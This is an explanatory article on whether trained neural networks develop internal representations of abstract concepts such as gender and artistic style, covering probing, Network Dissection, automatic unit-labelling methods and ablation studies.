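# Do Trained Networks Form Internal Representations of Abstract Concepts Such as Gender and Artistic Style?

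## What it means for a network to represent a concept

An artificial neural network is a program that learns a task from examples rather than from rules written by programmers. The programmers supply many inputs with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts millions of internal numbers until the program's answers come close to the right ones. Parts of the network can come to represent things that those answers never mention. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) examined a network they had trained to sort photographs into 205 types of place, such as bedroom or art gallery. They found six elements inside it that responded to lamps, although no training label mentioned a lamp.

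Lamps are solid objects with edges, and detecting them helps a network tell a bedroom from a street. It is less obvious that such a network would also acquire detectors for abstract concepts such as "woman" or "Baroque", although photographs of bedrooms and galleries also contain people and paintings. Some reports suggest that it might. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) lists gender, objects, textures, tense and sentiment among the concepts that earlier researchers had found single elements to detect. How much such a report establishes depends on what "detect" means.

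A network computes in stages called layers. A photograph enters as a grid of numbers that record the colour of each pixel. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's, and the last layer gives the answer, such as a score for each of the 205 places. The elements of a layer that produce these numbers are called units (many papers say "neurons"), and the number a unit produces for a given input is its activation. In a simple case, the unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. In the convolutional networks common in image work, a unit is a small filter that applies the same weights at every position in the picture, so it produces a map of activations, high where the picture matches the filter and low elsewhere. The activations of a whole layer together form a vector, an ordered list of numbers.

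Training sets a network's weights by comparing its output with a training signal, such as the name of the place for a scene network, the identity of the person for a face-recognition network, or the next word for a language model. After each comparison, the training procedure shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Nothing in this process specifies what a unit in the middle of the network should respond to.

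### Decodable, localised, used

Saying that a network represents gender can mean three different things. It may mean that gender is decodable, so that a simple outside classifier, called a probe, can predict it from the network's activations, usually using only a weighted sum of them (a linear probe). It may mean that gender is localised, with one or a few units carrying most of the information about it, rather than distributed over many units that each reveal little alone. Or it may mean that the network uses information about gender to produce its output.

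A toy network shows how these come apart. Suppose that it sorts photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes, and that one of its layers has just two units, A and B, with these activations:

| Photograph | A | B | A + B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, indoors | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| No woman, indoors | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Woman, outdoors | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No woman, outdoors | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

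The network classifies a photograph by adding the two activations: a total of 3 means indoors and a total of 1 means outdoors. A probe that subtracts B from A gets 1 if the photograph shows a woman and −1 if it does not, so "woman" is perfectly decodable. The concept is not localised, because an activation of 1 on unit A fits both a woman outdoors and a room with no woman in it. An observer who saw only unit A would guess correctly whether the photograph shows a woman about three times in four. The network also does not use the concept, since adding the activations cancels the difference that the probe measures.

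Knowing whether a concept has its own unit would not settle whether the network uses it either. Suppose the layer were rebuilt so that A is 1 for a woman and 0 otherwise, B is 1 indoors and 0 outdoors, and the answer depends on B alone. Unit A would detect women perfectly, but switching it off would not change the answer. A network can also use a concept that has no unit of its own. If the original layer were followed by a last step that reports whether a woman is present, that step could rely on A − B.

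A direction is a fixed weighted combination of units, such as A − B, and a concept may vary along a direction without belonging to any one unit. This affects ablation, which means switching off a unit or a direction to see what the network can no longer do. In the table's network, the right test of whether the network relies on "woman" is to remove the direction A − B by replacing both activations with their average. The totals stay at 3 and 1, and no answer changes. If an experimenter instead sets unit A to zero, no total reaches 3 and the network no longer recognizes any indoor scene, so the experimenter might wrongly conclude that it had relied on "woman".

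Real networks show the same separations. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) rotated a layer of 256 units in a scene network, replacing each unit with a random mixture of all 256. A rotation is reversible, so it destroys no information, and a linear probe can still read whatever it could read before. Yet the number of distinct concepts that matched at least one unit fell by 80%. Researchers therefore have to measure whether single units match concepts separately from whether a probe can read those concepts from the layer.

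Verb tense is the clearest example of a property that a probe can decode from a network even though the network doesn't use it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still identified the tense of new sentences with 78% to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and did about as well on networks trained with mixed tenses.

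More recent language models show a similar gap between what probes can decode and what the models answer. In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) gave eight models text descriptions of engineering sketches and asked how two shapes were related, for instance whether they were parallel or tangent. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0.125, probes on the models' activations scored between 0.68 and 0.73, while the models' own answers for the same pairs scored between 0.03 and 0.34. A little further training narrowed the gap considerably in the three models that received it, so a lack of information alone does not explain the models' poor answers.

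Evidence that a network uses a concept has to come from intervening on its activations. Bau and colleagues switched off 4 of the 512 units in one layer of a scene network, which responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other places dropped from 81.4% to 64.0% (chance is 50%). Switching off the 20 most important units lowered it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 scene types hardly changed. For concepts distributed across many units, the equivalent is to remove a direction. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard method, due to Elazar and colleagues, which is to find the direction with a probe, delete it from the activations, and measure how much worse the model performs.

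Another weakness of decodability is that it may owe little to training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, probed image networks whose weights were still random. In one of them, a linear probe classified both shapes and textures with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing, and on another set of images it classified colour perfectly. Training on one of these features lowered probe accuracy for the others, though it stayed above chance. Liang and colleagues found the same problem in language models. Probes for whether a whole sketch had too few constraints, too many or the right number scored 0.72 to 0.74 on trained models and 0.68 to 0.69 on untrained copies. A probe result for gender or style therefore means little until someone has run the same probe on an untrained network.

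Part of the confusion over "represent" arises because disciplines use the word differently. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, distinguishes internal states that merely carry information, states that hold useful information in a usable format (commonly judged by linear decodability), and states that actually affect what the system does. The review does not rank these definitions, and none of them requires a single unit to carry the concept. Machine-learning papers often use the loosest sense. Philosophers tend to require the causal one, and sometimes more. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds the condition that a representation must be able to misrepresent. For example, a unit that activates for a long-haired man is making a mistake if it represents "woman", but not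 if it represents "long hair".

That condition is hard to apply, because examples seldom show which concept a unit has. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, notes that where people see a plane, a network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Both descriptions fit the same photographs, so telling them apart requires pictures that fit only one, such as pictures of tubes that are not planes. Such pictures are not easy to collect for gender and style.

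### Degrees of emergence

Räz calls a concept emergent when the network learned it, nobody built it in, and it matches none of the labelled classes. A concept can be more or less emergent, depending on how much of it the training signal already contained.

At one end, the signal does not name the concept. The scene network's labels named places, never lamps. A face-recognition network's labels typically identify individuals without stating their gender. Such labels can still correlate with gender and so carry some information about it. Photographs of one individual nearly always show a person of the same apparent gender, and a scene category such as "beauty salon" is not gender-neutral.

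In the middle are networks whose training data contains the concept incidentally. OpenAI trained CLIP to match images with captions, without gender or style labels, but captions contain words such as "she" and "watercolour". Gendered words are common enough in captions that researchers derived gender labels from those of COCO, a standard set of photographs, and *REVISE* (2020), a tool for auditing image collections, relies on these labels. Language models also belong in the middle, since the next word they have to predict is often "he" or "she". A gender unit is less surprising in these models than in a scene network.

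In the most supervised case, people label the concept directly in the training data, as when a network is trained to classify faces as male or female or paintings by school. Finding a representation of the concept in such a network is not evidence that it emerged without supervision, but researchers can still study where and how the network represents it.

Placing a network on this scale takes care because training often has more than one stage. The networks in the tense experiment started from word vectors, which are lists of numbers representing words, learned in earlier training on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 75–84% to 60–63%. Most of the apparent learning had therefore taken place before training on the task began. To show that a concept was absent from the training signal, a researcher has to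 account for every stage, including the earlier training of any borrowed components.

### What "gender" and "style" refer to

In studies of images, "gender" nearly always means a label someone gave a photograph based on appearance. CelebA, a widely used set of celebrity faces, has a yes-or-no attribute called "Male", and *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) notes that its documentation says little about who assigned the labels or how they resolved ambiguous cases. According to *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020), a face-analysis system predicts a casual observer's report of how a person outwardly appears, not the person's identity. The categories are also coarse. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports that human annotators of another image set chose "nonbinary" for fewer than 1% of their perceived-gender labels, and attributes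 this mainly to the lack of visual cues. A "gender unit" in a face network is therefore at best a detector of this perceived, two-valued label.

In studies of language, "gender" can also mean grammatical gender, which classes nouns by the agreement they require. Even nouns for objects have it. *The Gender-GAP Pipeline* (2023) gives the example of the Italian *il libro* ("the book"), which is masculine. *ConGA* (2026), a set of guidelines for labelling gender in translation, states that the gender of inanimate nouns is purely a matter of word form and does not reflect natural gender. A probe that reads grammatical gender from an Italian model may therefore have found nothing to do with women and men.

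*Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé III, 2019) distinguishes several senses of gender even in text about people. Referential gender belongs to a mention of an actual person, as when "she" refers to a particular sister. Lexical gender belongs to a word even when the word refers to no one in particular, as "son" does in "Every son loves his parents". Social gender covers roles and expectations, which lead many readers of "My cousin is a librarian" to imagine a woman. These senses do not always match. Some men who perform in drag, for example, go by "she" on stage and "he" off it. Papers often leave open which sense they intend, so two studies can both report "a gender direction" but have measured different things. Devinney and Björklund (2022) surveyed 176 articles on gender bias in language processing and found that most never state what theory of gender they rely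 on.

"Style" is ambiguous in another way, because a single label bundles form, subject matter and period. Baroque paintings have strong contrasts of light and dark and figures caught in movement, but their painters also favoured certain subjects, such as martyrdoms and ecstatic saints, and worked roughly between 1600 and 1750. "Impressionist" goes with loose, visible brushwork, but also with riverbanks and boulevards, and with France in the 1870s and 1880s. A probe could separate the two schools by brushwork or by the clothes the figures wear. Computer scientists commonly distinguish content, meaning what a picture shows, from style, meaning how it is made, but art-historical labels mix the two. Art historians also disagree about which label a painting deserves, so these labels are an unreliable standard for checking a style detector.

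If a person traces the edge of a lamp in a photograph, a researcher can check whether a unit's activation map covers the same pixels. Gender and artistic style have no such outline. *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021) observes that no single aspect of appearance defines a person's gender expression, and its annotators could mark a person as feminine or masculine even when the face was out of sight. Style usually covers the entire canvas. The image collection behind *Network Dissection* has pixel-level outlines for most of its concepts but only whole-image labels for textures and scenes, and Bau and colleagues warn that a unit that matches a concept missing from the collection will score badly. A search built around outlined objects can therefore miss gender and style units in a network that contains both.

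## Matching single units to colours, textures and objects

To find out what a unit responds to, researchers can simply run thousands of pictures through the network, pick out the few that activate the unit most, and look for what they share. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, did this for single units and then for random directions, which combine units using randomly chosen weights. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top pictures for one unit shared a rounded stroke at the bottom. The top pictures for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left, which is just as easy to name. They found the same with photographs in AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time.

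Szegedy and colleagues concluded that meaning lies in a layer's activations as a whole, not in its individual units. If so, a "gender unit" would not be special, since almost any mixture of units could also be given a label. But they compared units and mixtures by eye and did not count how many of each had a clear theme.

The lamp detectors that Zhou and colleagues found in a scene network a year later seem to support the opposite conclusion. The researchers paid online workers to look at the 60 image regions that activated each unit most, name their common theme in a word or phrase, and mark the regions that did not fit. In each layer, about 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their regions. Of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, 15 detected buildings, 9 detected people, and 115 detected no object.

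The nine people units differed in the size of the figures or in what the people were doing. Workers were free to type "woman", but the researchers then mapped the workers' answers onto the categories of an existing image collection, and they would probably have put that answer under "person".

The two studies do not strictly conflict. Zhou and colleagues never tested random directions the same way, so their units could be meaningful without being more meaningful than any other direction. Settling whether they were required a score that could be computed in the same way for a unit and for a random mixture of units.

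### How Network Dissection scores a unit

Bau and colleagues built such a score in *Network Dissection*. They began by merging five labelled image collections into one, called Broden, whose concepts fall into six categories:

| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept | How the concept is marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | Whole image |
| Object | 584 | 491 | Outline |
| Part | 234 | 854 | Outline |
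| Material | 32 | 1,703 | Outline |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | Whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | Every pixel, automatically |

These counts add up to 1,376, but the paper gives a total of 1,197, probably because some words occur in more than one category. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

The method treats each unit as if its job were to outline one of these concepts, and measures how well it does. It runs every Broden image through the network and records the unit's activation map. It then sets a threshold for that unit, at the level that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. Activation maps are much coarser than the pictures (a map may be only 13 positions wide), so the method enlarges each map to the size of the picture, filling in the new values by interpolation. The pixels where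 the enlarged map reaches the threshold form the unit's mask, M. The pixels that people have labelled with the concept form another mask, L. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), summed over the images x:

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

The numerator is the number of pixels in both masks, and the denominator is the number in at least one. If a unit exceeds its threshold on 200 pixels, lamps cover 1,000 pixels, and 100 pixels belong to both, the union is 200 + 1,000 − 100 = 1,100 pixels, so the score is 100/1,100, or about 0.09.

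Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if its score is above 0.04. This standard is lenient, since the unit in this example would count as a lamp detector even though it misses nine-tenths of the lamp pixels and half of the pixels it highlights lie outside the lamps. They report that a different cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the work, reports bus and aeroplane detectors with scores above 0.25. A unit that passes the cut-off for several concepts is labelled with the one that has the highest score. The score for a whole layer is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector.

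### Colours first, objects later

In AlexNet trained on scenes, colour and texture detectors dominate the early layers, and more detectors for objects and parts appear in the last convolutional layer. The extended version gives figures for the units that people could describe consistently, sorted by the kind of description:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
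| Units in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Units people could describe | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture or material | 19 | 55 | 66 | 81 | 31 |
| Object or part | 2 | 22 | 122 | 144 | 130 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Human labels judged descriptive | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Automatic labels judged descriptive | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

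In the first layer, 55 of the 57 describable units respond to a colour or a texture. By the fifth layer, two-thirds respond to an object or a part of one. If any unit responds to an abstract concept such as gender or style, it is therefore more likely to be near the end of a network than near the beginning.

The last two rows come from a check with human raters. Each rater saw 15 pictures with a unit's most active regions highlighted and judged whether a given phrase described most of those regions. Some phrases came from people and some from Network Dissection, and the raters did not know which. At the top layer, they accepted 71% of the Network Dissection phrases and 91% of the human ones. The 71% is somewhat inflated because the check left out the 62 units in that layer that people could not describe.

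The automatic labels were also much better for objects than for textures. At the top layer, raters accepted 75% of the automatic labels for object units but only 39% for texture units, compared with 96% of the human labels for texture units. Texture is the closest category in Broden to artistic style, so the method is weak on the concepts most relevant to a search for style. For example, it labelled one unit "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines", and another "chequered" where people saw windows.

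### Testing units against random directions

Bau and colleagues used this score to test Szegedy's claim directly. The rotation described in the previous section replaced the units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random directions, which lowered the number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80%.

A rotation does not have to lower that number, because it can create detectors as well as destroy them. In the two-unit toy network of the previous section, neither A nor B matches a concept, but turning the axes by 45 degrees produces multiples of A + B, which matches "indoors", and of A − B, which matches "woman". If trained units were no more meaningful than random directions, gains and losses should roughly balance. Instead, the count fell sharply, and partial rotations lowered it more as the angle grew. The extended version repeated the full rotation ten times on a scene network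 and on an object network, and the count dropped in both.

Later layers that first apply the inverse of a rotation give exactly the same answers as before, because a rotation loses no information. In the extended version, Zhou and colleagues also tested whether later layers could learn to work with rotated activations without being given the inverse. They froze the lower part of a scene network and retrained the upper part. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original activations and to 51.7% with the rotated ones.

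One of the mixtures in the extended version may explain why random directions looked so meaningful in 2013. Its top pictures consistently showed heads, so an observer would have called it a head detector, but its overlap with heads across the whole image collection was lower than the best single unit's. The few pictures at the extreme of any direction tend to resemble one another. Szegedy and colleagues noted that their method did not explain what happens on the remaining pictures.

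The rotation test shows that single units match concepts better than random directions do, but it does not show whether a carefully chosen direction might match a concept better than any unit does. A network also does not need detectors in single units to perform well. When Bau and colleagues trained the scene network with batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training, the number of detectors fell significantly while accuracy went from 50.0% to 50.5%.

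### Why gender and style stayed out of reach

Broden has no category for social attributes or artistic styles, and a unit can only receive a label from its list. A unit for an unlisted concept may therefore score well under the wrong name, a problem that goes beyond Bau and colleagues' warning that unlisted concepts score badly. Suppose that heads cover 1,000 pixels in a collection of images, 400 of them on women and 600 on men, and that a unit exceeds its threshold on 200 pixels, all on women's heads. Its score for "head" is 200/1,000, or 0.20, so the method identifies it as a good head detector. If someone had outlined women's heads separately, the unit would have scored 200/400, or 0.50, for that concept. Similarly, a unit that responds to Impressionist brushwork might be labelled a texture detector.

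Even if "woman" and "Impressionist" were added to the list, units that detect them could fail the test, because the threshold limits each unit's mask to about 0.5% of the pixels and so limits the score of a common concept. If half of the pixels in a set of paintings belonged to Impressionist works, a unit that responded only to those works could score at most 0.005/0.5, or 0.01, which is below the required 0.04. By the same arithmetic, a concept that covers more than an eighth of the pixels can never pass. This is not a problem for Broden's scene and texture labels, because each applies to few images. To test for a two-valued label such as gender in a collection of portraits, a researcher would have to raise the share of pixels allowed into the mask or use a different score.

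A later version of Network Dissection replaced the hand-drawn outlines with those of a segmentation model, a network that labels each pixel. Oikarinen and Weng (2022) point out in *CLIP-Dissect* that the list of concepts is still limited, now to those the segmentation model has learned to outline.

### Labelling units in free text

The obvious remedy is to allow any words as labels, as Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) did in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* with a system called MILAN. They collected the 15 most activating images for each of about 20,000 units in seven networks, marked the active regions, and had three people describe what each set had in common. They then trained a captioning model on the 60,000 descriptions. Given the most activating regions for a new unit, the model estimates how likely a person would be to describe them with a particular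 phrase.

The most likely phrase is often a vague one that fits many units. MILAN therefore also estimates how common each phrase is in general, and picks the phrase with the highest value of

log p(d | regions) − 0.2 × log p(d).

Suppose a unit responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone. The captioning model might give "animals" a probability of 0.10 and "grass near animals" 0.08, while the phrases' general probabilities are 0.05 and 0.001. "Animals" then scores about −1.70 and "grass near animals" about −1.14, so the unit gets the more specific label.

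In tests on networks left out of its training, MILAN's descriptions matched people's more closely than Network Dissection's labels did. MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38 on a text-similarity scale with a maximum of 1, while Network Dissection scored between 0.21 and 0.25. But MILAN can make large errors, such as describing a unit that responds to brass instruments, among other things, as detecting noodle dishes.

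MILAN also led to one of the few reports of gender in single units of an object classifier. Hernandez and colleagues tested whether blurring the faces in training photographs stops a network from learning about faces. They compared networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs labelled by the objects they show, with networks trained on a copy of it with blurred faces. To find face units, they searched MILAN's descriptions for words such as "face" and "nose" and inspected the results by hand. They found 213 face units in the networks trained on the original photographs and 142 in those trained on the blurred copy. Several of these units appeared to respond preferentially to women's faces or to Asian faces, including some in a network trained on blurred faces.

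ImageNet's labels name objects, so a unit for women's faces would be a gender detector that the network learned without gender labels. But the evidence for one is thin. Hernandez and colleagues describe the preference as not exclusive, and they judged it from each unit's top images, which cannot show whether the unit responds to women or to long hair or make-up. Nobody measured the units' responses to matched sets of women's and men's faces. That measurement matters most because top images easily misled the observers of random directions.

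Oikarinen and Weng's method, CLIP-Dissect, labels units without human descriptions by using CLIP, the model trained to match images with captions, to score how well words fit pictures. The method records a unit's activation for each picture in a large set. From the 20,000 most common English words, it then chooses the one that CLIP matches most strongly to the pictures with high activations, correcting for words that fit many units. Labelling five layers of a ResNet-50 network took under 4 minutes, compared with 55 minutes for MILAN and more than 4 hours for Network Dissection. Oikarinen and Weng judged the label a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen units.

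Because the method has so many words to choose from, its labels can go beyond objects to include "graduating" and "nursery". But the labels depend on CLIP's associations. When Oikarinen and Weng used a set of pictures with no dogs in it, the method still named the right breed for 46 of 118 dog-breed units, based only on how similar CLIP rated the other pictures to that breed. This is useful when the picture set is incomplete, but it can mislead when the concept is gender. A unit that responds to long hair could be labelled "woman" because CLIP links the two. Oikarinen and Weng mention the related problem that the method sometimes gives a unit a higher-level label than it warrants.

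The largest survey with this method suggests that researchers have rarely looked at social or artistic labels. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) applied CLIP-Dissect to four vision transformers. These networks divide a picture into patches that can all exchange information from the first layer on, so their design doesn't force them to build up from local detail. Concepts still appeared in much the same order as in AlexNet. Colours dominated the first layer, where one network had 19 units labelled "green", but almost disappeared by the last, where objects, plants and animals dominated.

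Dorszewski and colleagues kept only labels that fitted better than the average for their layer, and just 1,450 of the 20,000 words remained. They sorted these into nine groups:

| Group | Words | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and machines | 449 | furniture, violin |
| Places and buildings | 270 | library, cabin |
| Natural elements and organisms | 254 | elephant, mushroom |
| Activities | 154 | golf, cooking |
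| Abstract | 127 | itinerary, adorable |
| Textures and materials | 74 | tiles, woven |
| Colours | 45 | green, turquoise |
| Names | 43 | firefox, merlin |
| Unknown | 34 | aaa, slashdot |

None of the groups is for people, social attributes or styles of art. Any word for gender or style among the 1,450 would be counted under another heading, perhaps "abstract", so the published percentages don't show whether such units exist. Single units may also be concentrated on very few themes. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) found that the most common label in a newer ResNet-50 was "dog", which applied to more than 146 of 2,048 units.

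### Newer methods that test their own labels

MILAN and CLIP-Dissect choose a label without testing it on new pictures. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) added that test. Its system describes the images that most activate a unit, uses a language model to condense the descriptions into candidate labels, generates new pictures for each candidate, and keeps the label whose pictures activate the unit most strongly.

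In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) repeat the check to find better labels. A language model proposes a label, an image generator produces five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on them becomes the label's score. The language model then uses the scores so far to propose a better label, and the process runs for ten rounds. One unit's early labels included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and its final label was "weightlifting". On average, 25% of the winning labels were not in the starting list of ImageNet class names.

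To compare methods, Zaigrajew and colleagues used *CoSy* (2024), a benchmark that generates pictures from a unit's label. Its score is the probability that a generated picture activates the unit more than an ordinary picture does, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LINE averaged 0.95, CLIP-Dissect 0.84 and Bai and colleagues' system 0.76. LINE has an advantage because it chooses labels with the same image generator as the benchmark. It still came first on a test without generated pictures, but by a smaller margin.

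A label can also score high on this test without being specific enough. If a unit responds only to women's faces, the label "face" may still score well above the controls, because many of the pictures generated for it will show women. Distinguishing "face" from "woman's face" requires pictures of men's faces. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) takes a step toward this by giving labelling models contrasting examples, though it tests the method on everyday photographs and images of skin lesions.

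LINE is especially unlikely to produce labels for style, because it generates each picture from a prompt that begins "A realistic photo of a", followed by the label. If a unit responds to soft washes of colour in any subject and the label is "watercolour", the generator may produce a photograph of a painting on a wall or of a box of paints. Zaigrajew and colleagues also observed that one generator tends towards photographic realism and another towards a cinematic look, so a style-sensitive unit might respond to the generator's style whatever the label was. The units they discuss respond to things such as volcanoes, steam trains and exercise, and they report that the method can fail on labels too abstract for the generator to draw.

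Researchers who have reported social concepts in image networks have usually searched for them deliberately. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026), for instance, sorts pictures by demographic label and then searches for internal features active in only one group. Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024), in *Linking in Style*, did not use such labels. They connected the second-to-last layer of an object classifier to an image generator to see how raising or lowering one unit's activation changed the generated picture. They report that some single units represent "gender or color".

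This is a more direct demonstration than a set of top images, because only the one unit's activation is changed. But the generator turns that change into a picture, and it may alter hair, face shape and clothing together if they usually go together in its training photographs. Wehrheim and colleagues automatically measured changes in features such as eyes, ears and legs across all 2,048 units. They did not measure gender this way, so they give examples of gender units but no count.

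## Why training on one task produces concepts nobody labelled

If a classifier trained only on object labels contains units for gender, something in its training must have favoured them. In *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues hypothesized that the units that emerge represent concepts the network needs for its task. A scene classifier's error depends only on how well it names the place. But a lamp makes a bedroom more likely than a street, so weights that detect lamps reduce the error, and training strengthens them.

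People can think of a use for almost any unit once they have found it, which is a problem for this explanation. Researchers can test the explanation more fairly by changing the task to see whether the concepts change too, or by switching units off to see which answers get worse.

### Changing the training task

Bau and colleagues compared AlexNet networks trained on different tasks by counting how many distinct concepts had a detector in the last convolutional layer. Scene training produced detectors for more concepts, including more objects, than training on ImageNet's object names. Most scenes contain several objects, so recognising objects is an intermediate step in classifying scenes, whereas it is the final output of the ImageNet network. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels, because the photographs also differ. ImageNet pictures usually centre on one object, while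 scene pictures show whole rooms and streets.

Self-supervised networks, which take their training signal from unlabelled pictures or video, formed many texture detectors and few object detectors. One such network puts the shuffled pieces of a photograph back in order, and another predicts the sound that accompanies a video frame. The sound network did form some object detectors, and Bau and colleagues point out that recognizing people and cars would help it predict sounds. In the extended version, Zhou and colleagues trained a network from scratch to write captions, and many object detectors emerged. Text networks show a similar contrast. Translation networks had a unit for tense, but a network that only copies sentences showed little sign of one.

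One of the self-supervised networks was trained to add colour to grey photographs, and it formed almost no colour detectors. Bau and colleagues count this in favour of their hypothesis, but the support is weak, because the result may only reflect the input. The network never receives any colour, so its units cannot respond to it. Its task also involves predicting which parts of a photograph are green, so the hypothesis alone might have led one to expect units for likely colours.

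Retraining a single network on a new task is a better test, because the starting point stays the same. Zhou and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and retrained it on scenes. A unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls, and two other dog units came to detect horses and cows, which are common in scene categories such as "pasture". When they retrained a scene network on ImageNet, several units became dog detectors. But about half of the units kept their concept in each direction (139 and 135 of 256). Of the 117 units that changed when the ImageNet network was retrained on scenes, 96 moved to a concept with a similar shape, texture or colour. The new task therefore changes the concepts, but a network may also contain a concept because it was useful for an earlier task.

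Object detectors appear early in training. In the scene network, they began to emerge after about 10,000 of the 300,000 training steps. Each step used 256 images, so this was roughly one pass through the 2.4 million training photographs. Some units detected a related concept first. Two, for example, detected roads before switching to cars and aeroplanes.

When Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 units to 768, individual units detected many more distinct concepts, but accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point. The narrower network did about as well without single-unit detectors for the extra concepts, so the task cannot have needed them. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts. Perhaps only a limited number of concepts help with naming scenes, or AlexNet cannot separate any more.

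### Switching units off

A concept that helps with the task should also affect the network's answers. In a 2020 study, Bau and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, a larger network trained to sort photographs into 365 types of scene. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts of objects, 12 materials and 8 colours.

One of these units, number 150, detects aeroplanes. There is no aeroplane label, but five of the scene labels relate to aviation: airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway. Photographs of these places do not always show an aeroplane, so the labels are only a rough guide to which ones do. Bau and colleagues tested the unit on new pictures from ImageNet, which has two classes of aeroplane. A simple cut-off on the unit's activation separated these from the other classes with 85.6% balanced accuracy, a measure that weights aeroplanes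 and everything else equally, so guessing scores 50%.

Bau and colleagues then removed units and measured how well the network could tell each scene type from all the others. They ranked the units by importance on the training pictures and ran the tests on separate ones. They also tried the reverse, keeping only the 20 most important units. For ski resorts, the results were:

| Units switched off | Ski resort against the rest (chance 50%) | All 365 scene types (chance 0.27%) |
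|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The 20 most important units alone are enough to recognize most ski resorts. The same is true of the other scene types. Removing the 20 most important units for a scene type lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

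Some of this follows from the method, since the units were chosen because removing them lowered accuracy. The concepts they match are more telling. The four units whose removal lowered accuracy most match snow, mountains, houses and trees, all of which belong in a ski resort. Bau and colleagues also found that units important to many scene types match a concept more closely than units important to one or none. That fits the hypothesis well, because a snow detector can help the network recognise several types of scene.

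These networks were still trained with labels for hundreds of kinds of place. To find out whether concepts depend on such labels, Bau and colleagues examined image generators, which learn from unlabelled photographs to turn random numbers into realistic pictures. In a generator of church scenes, they switched off the 20 units that best matched trees. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures, and the generator filled the gaps with plausible walls and windows. Forcing 20 door units to a high activation added doors to buildings, in a size and style that suited each building, but almost never added one to a tree or the sky.

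A network can therefore learn object concepts without human labels if representing objects helps with its task, as it does in drawing a convincing church. But the units that best matched a concept did not fully account for it. Nearly half of the tree area remained after the removal, and a kitchen generator could draw large windows without activating its window unit.

### Whether selective units matter

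An earlier study had suggested that units with a clear preference are not especially important. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit prefers one class of images:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for its preferred class, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for ski resorts and 1 for everything else scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1), or 0.5. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1.

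Morcos and colleagues then switched off units one at a time. In a network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had almost no relation to how much its removal hurt performance (a rank correlation of 0.095). In a network for small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, though the early layers accounted for most of this. In an ImageNet network, selective units were no more important than the rest. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units may be misleading.

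They also had evidence that networks that generalize well depend less on any one unit. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could only memorize, lost accuracy faster as units were removed than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same true labels, the five that did best on new pictures also held up better when units were removed than the five that did worst.

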